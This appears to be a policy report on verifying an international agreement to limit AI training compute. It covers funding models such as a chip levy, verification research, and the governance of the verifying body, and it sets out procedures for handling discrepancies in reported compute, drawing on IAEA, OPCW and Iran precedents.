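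| US-China secretariat | The two largest AI powers only | Borrowed from national agencies | Months, if leaders agree | Low elsewhere | Either government |
| Coalition with a technical body | Every member's declared sites | New staff, national intelligence | Fast once in force | Disputed | US or China |
| Network of institutes | What others volunteer | Strongest | Immediate | Moderate | Nobody, but it binds nobody |

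No host does well on every criterion, so governments could divide the job among several. The institutes could design and test the methods, a US-China staff could try them out at a few sites in each country, and a treaty agency could take over once other states had reason to join. The UN panel could publish the science without seeing any confidential data. If two governments start the system, they may get used to deciding for everyone, and a later treaty would have to take that power away from them.

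### Dues that members may not pay

National governments pay for auditors out of taxes. Most international bodies depend on assessed contributions, annual dues that members owe according to an agreed scale. Under the UN's scale for 2025 to 2027, which is based mainly on national income, the United States owes 22% of the total and China 20%.

Existing international verification agencies have small budgets. The IAEA has about 2,500 staff and a regular budget of a little over €400 million a year, of which roughly €150 million pays for safeguards. Members add voluntary contributions for particular projects. The OPCW has a budget of around €80 million a year and about 500 staff.

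Members often pay late. In both agencies, a member that owes two full years of dues can lose its vote. This is a weak threat to a large contributor, which can do more damage by not paying than it suffers by losing its vote. The United States stopped paying its 22% share of the budget of UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, in 2011 after the agency admitted Palestine. It lost its vote two years later and still did not pay. UNESCO had to cut programmes and freeze hiring.

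When a verification agency runs short of money, it carries out fewer inspections. States that declared chemical weapons had to reimburse the OPCW for inspecting the weapons' destruction. Several paid late, and in 2001 a cash shortage forced the agency to cancel many planned inspections. A state that wanted fewer inspections could delay its payments instead of openly refusing inspectors entry.

The MIRI draft is especially exposed to this problem because only members of the Executive Council would pay. With two members paying equal shares, either could halve the budget by withholding its share. Either could also block the budget's adoption, which requires consensus in the Council. A reserve equal to one year's spending would let the technical body keep working during a dispute.

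Governments sometimes pay for monitoring before a treaty is in force. Signatories of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, for example, spend roughly $130 million a year on its sensors and data centre.

### Bodies with revenue of their own

The European Coal and Steel Community, which six countries founded in the early 1950s, raised its own money. From 1953 its executive, the High Authority, charged coal and steel producers a levy on the value of their output. The rate rose from 0.3% to 0.9% within the year, and the High Authority needed member governments' approval to go above 1%. Companies paid the levy directly to the High Authority, so no finance ministry could hold the money back. The steady income also helped the High Authority to borrow, and in 1954 the United States lent it $100 million.

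The levy worked only if companies reported their output honestly. The High Authority could check their books and fine those that gave false information. For a related charge on scrap metal, it demanded some Italian steelmakers' electricity bills to check how much scrap they had used, since melting more scrap takes more power. The companies refused, and in 1962 the Community's court upheld the demand. A chip levy could also use electricity bills as a check, but it would need a court whose rulings national authorities would enforce. The Community's six members had agreed to such a court, but few rival states have done so since.

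The international funds that compensate victims of tanker oil spills may be a more realistic model for an AI agreement, because their members give up less power. Under the main fund, set up by a 1992 convention, any company that receives more than 150,000 tonnes of certain oils by sea in a year has to contribute. Each government reports how much each of these companies received. The fund works out what it needs for claims and running costs, then bills the companies in proportion to their reported tonnage.

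When a government files no report, the fund cannot bill that country's importers accurately, and companies elsewhere make up the difference. Missing reports became a chronic problem, and the members eventually decided to withhold compensation from a state's public authorities if its reports were two or more years overdue, until it filed them. Fishermen and hotels could still receive their money. An additional fund, created in 2003 for very large spills, is stricter: it pays nothing for damage in a state with missing reports, and the refusal becomes permanent if the state does not file within a year of a warning.

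These rules put pressure only on governments that expect to need compensation. A state with little tanker traffic loses almost nothing by ignoring them. A similar 1996 convention for other hazardous cargoes stalled partly because states did not report their cargoes, so negotiators revised it in 2010 to make reports a condition of joining. An AI agreement could likewise require a state to file its chip register before it gains a vote or access to other members' findings.

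### A levy of $25 a chip

A budget of $500 million a year, about as much as the IAEA's regular budget, could fund the 2,300 inspectors that Shavit's scheme would need to enforce MIRI's limit, at $200,000 each, and leave $40 million for everything else. Divided among the 20.2 million AI chips in Epoch AI's count, the budget would come to about $25 a chip each year, which is less than 0.1% of the price of a $30,000 chip.

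The levy would draw money from different places than assessed contributions would. The table is based on a levy proportional to computing power, using Epoch AI's estimated shares of 72% for the United States and about 10% for China. These shares reflect where chips are located, although some have foreign owners.

| Way of raising $500 million | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
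| UN scale | $110 million | $100 million | $290 million |
| Equal shares for two Council members | $250 million | $250 million | Nothing |
| Levy on computing power | $360 million | $50 million | $90 million |

American companies would object to paying seven times as much as Chinese ones, though $360 million is a small sum for an industry that spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres. Congress might object more strongly to an international body that taxes Americans directly. The United States could collect the charge itself and pass it on, but then the body's funding would again depend on a national government.

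A flat charge per chip is simpler than one based on computing power, but it favours owners of the fastest chips. Nvidia's chips make up about half of the total number but over 66% of the computing power. Their owners would pay around $250 million under a flat charge and at least $330 million under one based on computing power.

Either kind of levy needs the chip register first. If owners registered only 60% of their chips, the charge would have to rise to $41 to bring in the same amount, and honest owners would be paying for inspectors to look for unregistered chips. A charge this low is unlikely to be the reason anyone hides a chip, though it would give owners who already want to hide one another reason to do so.

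The agreement could start raising money before the register is complete by charging a levy on new chips at the factory, where a few companies handle almost all of them. If factories shipped 10 million chips in a year, a levy of $50 per chip would raise the $500 million. But chip owners would not get a yearly bill reminding them to update the register. Chinese factories would have to pay on the same terms, or the levy would give Chinese chips a small price advantage.

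An agency that earned more whenever companies installed more chips would have a conflict of interest, especially if its job included limiting that growth. The oil funds avoid this problem by setting the budget first and then dividing it. Under the same method, if the number of chips doubled, the charge per chip would fall to about $12 and the agency's income would stay the same.

### Paying for research before there is an agreement

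Much of the technology for checking how chips are used is still unproven. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimates that barely 50 people worldwide are working on it, even by some optimistic measures.

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories claimed that companies were close to fully automating AI research, that this would be seriously risky, and that the ability to control the pace would help. IFP notes that the letter gave no specific justification for these claims. IFP finds empirical support for the first and considers the other two plausible but hard to measure.

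The letter's signatories know more than most outsiders about what their companies are building. But those companies compete with one another, so a slowdown that applied to all of them would hurt each one less than slowing down alone. This interest does not make the letter wrong, but it is why governments should pay for their own evidence.

IFP recommends a package of research that would be useful even if no country ever signed an agreement. The package centres on a consortium of government, industry and philanthropy, which CAISI would help to lead. The consortium would decide what governments and companies need to verify and by when, give engineers grants, and provide equipment on which they could test their devices and try to break them. The cost of equipment is a serious obstacle for small teams, because one modern AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack over $3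 million and a good test cluster tens of millions.

The consortium would also run competitions. In the simpler kind, it would publish a well-defined problem, such as working out what a chip is doing from its power use, and pay whoever solved it. In the more ambitious kind, teams would each receive a small cluster of less than 1 megawatt and sign mock agreements about how to use it. They could then win prizes for breaking an agreement undetected or proving that another team had broken one. This would produce evidence from opponents who are trying hard to win, which most current studies lack.

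| Item | Proposed or estimated cost |
|---|---|
| CAISI, with 184 staff | At least $84 million a year |
| CAISI, according to the America First Policy Institute | $50–100 million a year |
| Test cluster for verification devices | Tens of millions of dollars |
| Trial version of a highly secure data centre | $37–50 million |
| Full-size version | $277–345 million |

The last two estimates, from the research organisation RAND, are for a building that protects models from theft rather than one designed for inspections, but a jointly checked data centre would need similar walls, guards and shielding. Most of the figures above are proposals. CAISI's budget would cover far more than verification, and Congress has not agreed to the $84 million.

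IFP also wants the US Defense Department's research agency to build working prototypes, as it did for detecting nuclear tests. The agency began that work, Project Vela, in 1959, four years before the first test ban. The comparison is limited because the United States could place Vela's satellites and seismometers where it liked, whereas many AI monitoring devices would have to be installed inside Chinese data centres, and Chinese engineers would have to trust them.

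Trust will be harder to win because the same IFP report recommends tighter export controls to extend the American lead. IFP argues that this is compatible with cooperation, since a longer lead would give the United States time to manage the risks and more leverage in talks. A Chinese official could reasonably suspect that an American-led consortium would design its devices to help the United States keep that lead. IFP does propose that the two governments discuss which verification technologies to use, and that the network of AI institutes work with China's. Joint competitions would be a cheap way to begin, since a Chinese team that had broken an American device and then seen it repaired would have better grounds for trusting it.

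### Power, incumbents and countries without chips

A body that knows where every AI chip is and can forbid a training run would hold unusual power. Scher and his colleagues accept that governments could abuse parts of their plan, such as gathering chips into monitored sites and tracking researchers. To limit abuse, they suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries. They also argue that the present course is worse, because if a private company built a controllable superintelligence, one to ten people might end up in charge of the most powerful technology in history.

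This comparison will persuade only readers who think superintelligence is likely to arrive soon. Readers who doubt it will see a certain increase in state power weighed against a speculative one. The safeguards matter to both groups, and the draft's main safeguard, the double veto, protects some countries better than others. The United States and China could each stop the technical body from harming their own interests, but neither would have much reason to use its veto on behalf of France or India. Under the draft, a French company wanting to train a model with more than 10²² FLOP would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector, and would have to show the coalition's staff all its code and data.

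Independent review would protect outsiders better than the veto does. A court or panel from other countries could hear complaints that inspectors had refused a run for commercial reasons. The agreement could also require inspectors to explain a refusal within a fixed time.

IFP has a different concern about power, which is that new measures should not create regulators that someone is likely to misuse, for instance by concentrating power in a few companies. Its own consortium carries some of this risk, because the largest AI and chip companies would help design the devices that later monitor them. IFP argues that working with companies, philanthropists and other governments would bring in expertise that the US government lacks. The companies' expertise would help build the devices, but other people can judge them, and governments could require published designs and testers whom the companies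 do not pay.

A limit on training can also protect companies that trained their models early. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models using more than 10²⁴ FLOP, according to Scher and colleagues. Under their draft, the owners could keep using these models, while a new company could not train one with as much compute. This advantage is limited because anyone can download many of the models and build products on them, and because the draft restricts how much the owners can improve them. But the owners of the best closed models would keep their lead for as long as the ban lasted, perhaps decades. Governments could respond with price controls or compulsory licences, but people who propose compute limits usually discuss neither.

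Countries without AI chips have a different complaint, which is their lack of influence. The Atlantic Council points out that a handful of countries develop and test most of the influential models, while people elsewhere use them with little say over the standards. Tests designed in those few countries may also miss how a model behaves in other languages. The MIRI draft aims for global membership and offers members security and access to AI infrastructure, but the draft's Council would choose which other countries to invite to its discussions. The draft would also deny chips that need supervision to states that stay out, so a small country would have a strong reason to join even though it would have little influence as a member.

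The Atlantic Council proposes regional networks, such as the one African governments have begun to build through the Smart Africa AI Council. These networks could develop their own tests and contribute to common standards. Their work would improve the standards but would not give their members a vote on inspections. A treaty could create a governing board with elected seats for regions, like the IAEA's, without giving each seat a veto.

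Countries without chips would pay nothing under a chip levy, and the agreement could guarantee that not paying does not reduce their voting rights. One dollar of the $25 levy would provide about $20 million a year to train officials and pay for regional test centres. The training could help governments that seem willing to report but lack the skills, like some members of the Biological Weapons Convention.

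## Acting when the records do not match

Suppose a site with 10,000 H100s reports 3.9 million chip-hours of training for March, just under its monthly limit of 4 million, but sensors on its power supply indicate 5.5 million. At 40% utilisation, the difference of 1.6 million chip-hours would be enough for 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than twice the level at which MIRI's draft treaty bans a training run. The discrepancy could also come from a faulty sensor, or from a clerk who mislabelled training jobs as customer service. Governments need a procedure for finding the cause, and it will be easier to agree on one before anyone is under suspicion.

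### From a discrepancy to a response

The IAEA has the longest experience with such a procedure. According to UNIDIR (2020), the UN's disarmament research institute, IAEA staff first ask the state for clarification. If inspectors still suspect a violation, they report it to the director-general through the head of safeguards, according to *Exposing nuclear non-compliance*. The staff make only a technical assessment. The 35 countries on the Board of Governors decide whether the state is non-compliant, and VeSPoTec's *New Perspectives on Nuclear Verification* notes that this process can be political. If the Board finds non-compliance, it must report the state to the UN Security Council.

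Trevor Findlay, in *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting*, found that no non-compliance case had followed the IAEA's official process. He concluded that creativity and statecraft matter more than a rigid formula. That may be right for the last steps, but under an AI agreement there is less time to improvise in the early ones.

The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues sets deadlines for some steps:

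| Step | Who decides | Standard of proof | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconcile the records | Technical staff | Not stated | None |
| Ask for clarification | Any party | A concern | 36 hours to acknowledge, 5 days to explain |
| Inspect | Executive Council, by consensus | "Credible information" | Access within 24 hours |
| Make a finding | Executive Council | Not stated | None |
| Refer | Any party can appeal to the Security Council | Not stated | None |
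| Respond | The Council, or any party for "protective actions" | "Credible evidence" for protective actions | None |

Protective actions include sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes. The draft calls them a last resort, and the Council would review each one afterwards. But the United States would need China's consent to inspect a Chinese data centre and could bomb it without consent, even though the standard of proof is almost the same for both. More severe steps should require stronger evidence. An unexplained gap in the figures could justify a question, and a poor answer could justify a visit. A finding of breach should require at least two independent kinds of evidence, and an attack should require far more.

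### Telling a mistake from a breach

A state can break its nuclear safeguards agreement without building a bomb. VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna, separates *diversion*, the use of declared material for weapons, from *non-compliance*, and counts only six cases of non-compliance. Lesser failures are more common. Egypt came before the IAEA Board of Governors in 2005 for "repeated failures to report" material and facilities (Carnegie Endowment, 2013). The Board did not find Egypt non-compliant, but in 2011 it found Syria non-compliant and reported it to the UN Security Council.

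An AI agreement would need similar distinctions:

| Category | Example | Evidence that identifies it | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | A clerk misfiled some jobs | The original logs agree with the sensors | Correct the record |
| Late filing | The March report arrives in May | Hashes stored in March match the report | A reminder, then loss of voting rights |
| Refusal | The operator will not open its logs | The refusal itself | Switch off the chips until inspectors can check them |
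| Breach | The site ran a secret training job | Sensors and reruns both contradict the corrected report | A formal finding |

The direction of the errors can also help inspectors tell honest mistakes from deliberate misreporting. Honest mistakes should overstate training about as often as they understate it, so ten independent mistakes would all be understatements only about one time in a thousand. Inspectors should check the meter before concluding that the misreporting is deliberate, because a faulty meter can also be wrong in the same direction every month.

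Refusal needs its own category because otherwise a state could escape a finding by withholding the evidence. In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on one occasion, but chemical analysis indicated that it had done so several times. It then refused to let inspectors visit two sites that might have explained the difference. The IAEA's Board could report North Korea without proving where any extra plutonium was, because the agency could not verify that no nuclear material had gone to weapons. The MIRI draft similarly requires chips in data centres to be off if the technical body cannot get enough assurance about their use.

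### What Iraq changed

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, and checked the material Iraq had declared there. Iraq was working on uranium enrichment in other buildings at the same site. Many governments believed the IAEA had no authority to look for anything undeclared.

After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country, and they uncovered its nuclear weapons programme. The IAEA's Board then took the position that existing agreements required inspectors to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct. According to *On the scope of IAEA safeguards in Iran* (2013), the IAEA says the Board has confirmed this repeatedly since 1992.

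States that accept the Additional Protocol of 1997 must also declare, among other things, all the buildings on a nuclear site and any manufacture of centrifuge parts. Inspectors can take environmental samples and normally have access at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site. A two-hour rule would also suit data centres, where a hidden room may be next to a declared one. But the protocol is voluntary, and Iran stopped applying it in February 2021.

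### Iran and the missing uranium

*Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025) recounts how the IAEA has investigated undeclared nuclear work in Iran for over two decades. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran non-compliant because Iran had not explained uranium traces at undeclared sites, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined the attacks.

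ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) describes how the IAEA Board put off its report to the Security Council three times. The Board voted to report Iran on 9 September 2026, 454 days after the finding. An AI developer could complete seven consecutive 60-day training runs in that time.

Inspectors have not returned to the bombed sites. The IAEA says it has lost "continuity of knowledge", which Financial Express' *Where is Iran's enriched uranium?* explains as a monitoring gap so long that inspectors can no longer follow the material. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that they cannot verify the location or condition of 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium, or find another 8,599.6 kg enriched to lower levels. The highly enriched stock, at 60% enrichment, contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant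 quantities. The IAEA aims to detect a diversion of such material within a month, but by November 2026 it had been unable to check for 17 months.

*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that inspectors worked only at the undamaged Bushehr power plant during the previous quarter. They do not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025. They had planned to inspect it on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began, according to the Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*.

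None of this proves that Iran has diverted uranium. In January the agency warned Iran that, without reports and access, it would be unable to conclude that no uranium had been diverted (IAEA, 2026). By November it was unable to conclude this. Iran's ambassador says the attacks made safe access "materially impossible", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Western governments reply that the IAEA sees no technical obstacle. A government could refuse access because it feared more bombing or because it had hidden its uranium, so the refusal does not reveal Iran's motive.

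The Security Council is unlikely to act because Russia and China, which voted against the report, can veto any sanctions. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the resolution "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

The 2015 Iran nuclear deal got around the veto with a "snapback" rule, under which a complaint from one participant would restore earlier UN sanctions after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany invoked the rule on 28 August 2025, and the sanctions returned in late September. Iran responded by halting an inspection agreement it had reached with the IAEA earlier that month, as Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* reports. A penalty agreed in advance can therefore take effect as designed and still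 not produce compliance.

Detection gave governments a common set of facts and a legal basis for sanctions, but it did not bring the inspectors back. When one government tries to collect the missing information itself, it can make the inspectors' job harder. The United States has offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, and Iran says the reward could tempt IAEA staff to spy for Washington. Rewards under an AI agreement would look less partisan if the secretariat paid them.

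### The inspection nobody requests

No state demanded a challenge inspection in the Chemical Weapons Convention's first 25 years, and none seems to have done so since. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested one in April 2018, after a chemical attack in the town of Douma, instead of launching airstrikes.

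A state that requests an inspection has to accuse another government openly and may expose an intelligence source, and an inspection that finds nothing will help the accused. The host also gets 12 hours' notice before inspectors arrive in the country and can then take up to 108 hours to let them into the site. In those five days, the host probably could not remove 10,000 chips unnoticed, but it could delete a model in minutes.

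Syria joined the convention in 2013, and the OPCW came to believe that its declaration was incomplete, as Space War reported in May 2026. Members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, but the main questions stayed open until the Assad government fell in December 2024. Under the new government, inspectors have visited 20 locations and received more than 50,000 pages of documents, according to OPCW (2026). They think Syria may have been required to declare at least two of those locations. Inspectors had known for a decade that the declaration was incomplete, but they needed a cooperative government to find out what was missing.

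The INF Treaty gave each side a quota of short-notice inspections, starting at 20 a year. Inspectors used the quota routinely, so a visit did not imply that anyone had cheated. Scher and colleagues would also allow up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, but only on credible information and with the Council's consent. An AI agreement should also include some inspections that require neither.

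### Sixty-five days

Suppose sites report once a month. After a discrepancy, the operator has 14 days to explain and then 7 days to admit inspectors, who need another 14 days to analyse what they collect. If a prohibited run starts just after one report, 30 days pass before the next, and the finding may come 65 days after the start. If the run takes 60 days, the developer will by then have had the finished model for five days.

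If runs started at random times, inspectors would finish before the developer in five out of six cases. But a cheating developer can choose its starting date, and might even start shortly before a report if a few days of training would not stand out. If training shorter than ten days would go unnoticed, the longest delay would rise to 75 days.

Shorter deadlines create more work for honest operators. In an invented example, an agreement covers 200 sites, and 1% of reports contain an innocent discrepancy. Operators can explain 90% of these discrepancies within 14 days but only 60% within 5, and inspectors visit the site if the deadline passes without an explanation. Cutting the deadline from 14 days to 5 therefore raises the share of these discrepancies that lead to a visit from 10% to 40%.

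| Procedure | Longest time to a finding | Time left in the run | False alarms a year | Innocent sites inspected a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65 days | None | 24 | 2 |
| Access in 1 day | 59 days | 1 day | 24 | 2 |
| Analysis in 7 days | 58 days | 2 days | 24 | 2 |
| Clarification in 5 days | 56 days | 4 days | 24 | 10 |
| Weekly reports | 42 days | 18 days | 104 | 10 |
| Weekly reports, 5-day clarification, 1-day access | 27 days | 33 days | 104 | 42 |

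Weekly reports are the best single change because they save 23 days, compared with 9 for the shorter clarification period, and lead to about as many needless inspections. But they add 80 false alarms a year, perhaps more, because weekly figures vary more than monthly ones. The fastest procedure could overload the inspectors. If half of the sites were in one country, false alarms alone would use up the 20 challenge inspections a year that the MIRI draft allows there.

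The agreement could also require the operator to pause the suspect work while it answers. With monthly reports, this would stop a 60-day run halfway through. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, idling 10,000 H100s for 14 days costs $6.7 million, so 24 false alarms at sites of that size would cost honest operators about $160 million a year. If the pause began only after an operator had failed to explain the mismatch, it would affect two or three innocent sites and cost about $24 million a year, even if each pause lasted the full 21 days. But a prohibited run would be almost three-quarters complete before the pause began. In either case, inspectors would have to secure the saved checkpoints so that the developer could not finish the run elsewhere.

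### Choosing a response

Property owners in Liberia paid more tax only when a notice both showed that they had been identified and threatened penalties. Detection alone may not change governments' behavior either. The table compares the main responses proposed for AI.

| Response | Effect on a run in progress | Evidence it should require | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added monitoring | None by itself | An unexplained discrepancy | The host can refuse |
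| Switching off the site | Stops it | Inability to verify | The host can switch it on again |
| Cutting off new chips | None | A finding of breach | Weak against a state that makes its own |
| Sanctions | Usually too slow | A finding of breach | Vetoes, and costs to those who impose them |
| Other parties withdraw | None | A serious breach by a major power | May end the agreement |
| Sabotage or military strikes | May stop it | Near certainty | War, and loss of access |

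Switching off a site is the only peaceful response that works quickly enough to stop a run. It also does the least lasting harm if the suspicion is wrong, so it should come early. A ban on chip sales works more slowly. If a country's computing capacity had been growing 2.5-fold a year, like chip sales worldwide, a complete cut-off would leave it with 14% less capacity after 60 days than it would otherwise have had, and 60% less after a year.

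Scher and colleagues cite the 2025 strikes on Iran as a precedent for protective actions. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged three enrichment plants, but they also ended near-daily inspections, and governments now know less about Iran's uranium than before. Similarly, inspectors did not return to Iraq for almost four years after American and British bombing in December 1998. An attack on a data centre also might not eliminate the model, because there might be a copy somewhere else.

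Under the MIRI draft, a party that withdraws must give 12 months' notice and, under supervision, give up or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. The rule is meant to stop a country from leaving in order to race ahead, but it makes no exception for a country that leaves because its rival has cheated.

### Reciprocity between major powers

No international body can force the United States or China to comply. Each could veto a finding against itself in the draft's Executive Council and block sanctions in the Security Council. But each can withdraw something the other values, such as access to its sites, equipment sales or its own restraint.

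Other agreements already work this way. If a WTO member loses a dispute and does not comply, the winner can get permission to suspend trade concessions of equivalent value. When Russia suspended its participation in the New START nuclear treaty in 2023, the United States stopped sending Russia the same kinds of data and offered to resume if Russia did. Both governments said they would still respect the treaty's limits on warheads. By contrast, the United States withdrew from the INF Treaty in 2019 over Russian violations, which removed the limits on both sides.

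Whether reciprocity deters cheating on an AI agreement depends largely on how much a cheater can gain before its rival responds. If the rival takes 65 days to respond, the cheater gains a lead of about two months and then faces a competitor that no longer holds back. Cheating would leave it worse off if the agreement would otherwise have protected it for years, but may look worthwhile if automated AI research can produce a decisive advantage in two months. Reciprocity therefore works better when the agreement's limits are well below the level of danger and inspectors detect violations quickly.

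A threat to resume dangerous training is also hard to believe. If both governments believe such training could kill everyone, neither may want to carry out the threat, and a cheater could count on that. Threats of smaller responses are more credible. For example, if China refused inspectors entry to one large data centre, the United States could close a comparable one to Chinese inspectors and stop sending data about it.

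Scher and colleagues mention stronger options that they left out of their draft. The two governments could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's clusters, or build chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. They could also put important clusters in third countries, which could seize them. A permanent switch would attract hackers, and in a crisis each side might fear that the other would use its switch first. Expiring licences are less dangerous because governments would have some time to settle a dispute, but China has already objected to suspected back doors in American chips.

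Reciprocity does little for countries without chips, which have no training to resume and few sites to close, so they would need the larger powers to act for them. Any agreement should specify what reverses each response and who has to move first. Iran, for example, says inspections cannot resume under the threat of attack, while Western governments want the inspectors back now, and on 29 November Iran's nuclear chief added that the IAEA cannot demand inspections while it refuses to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).
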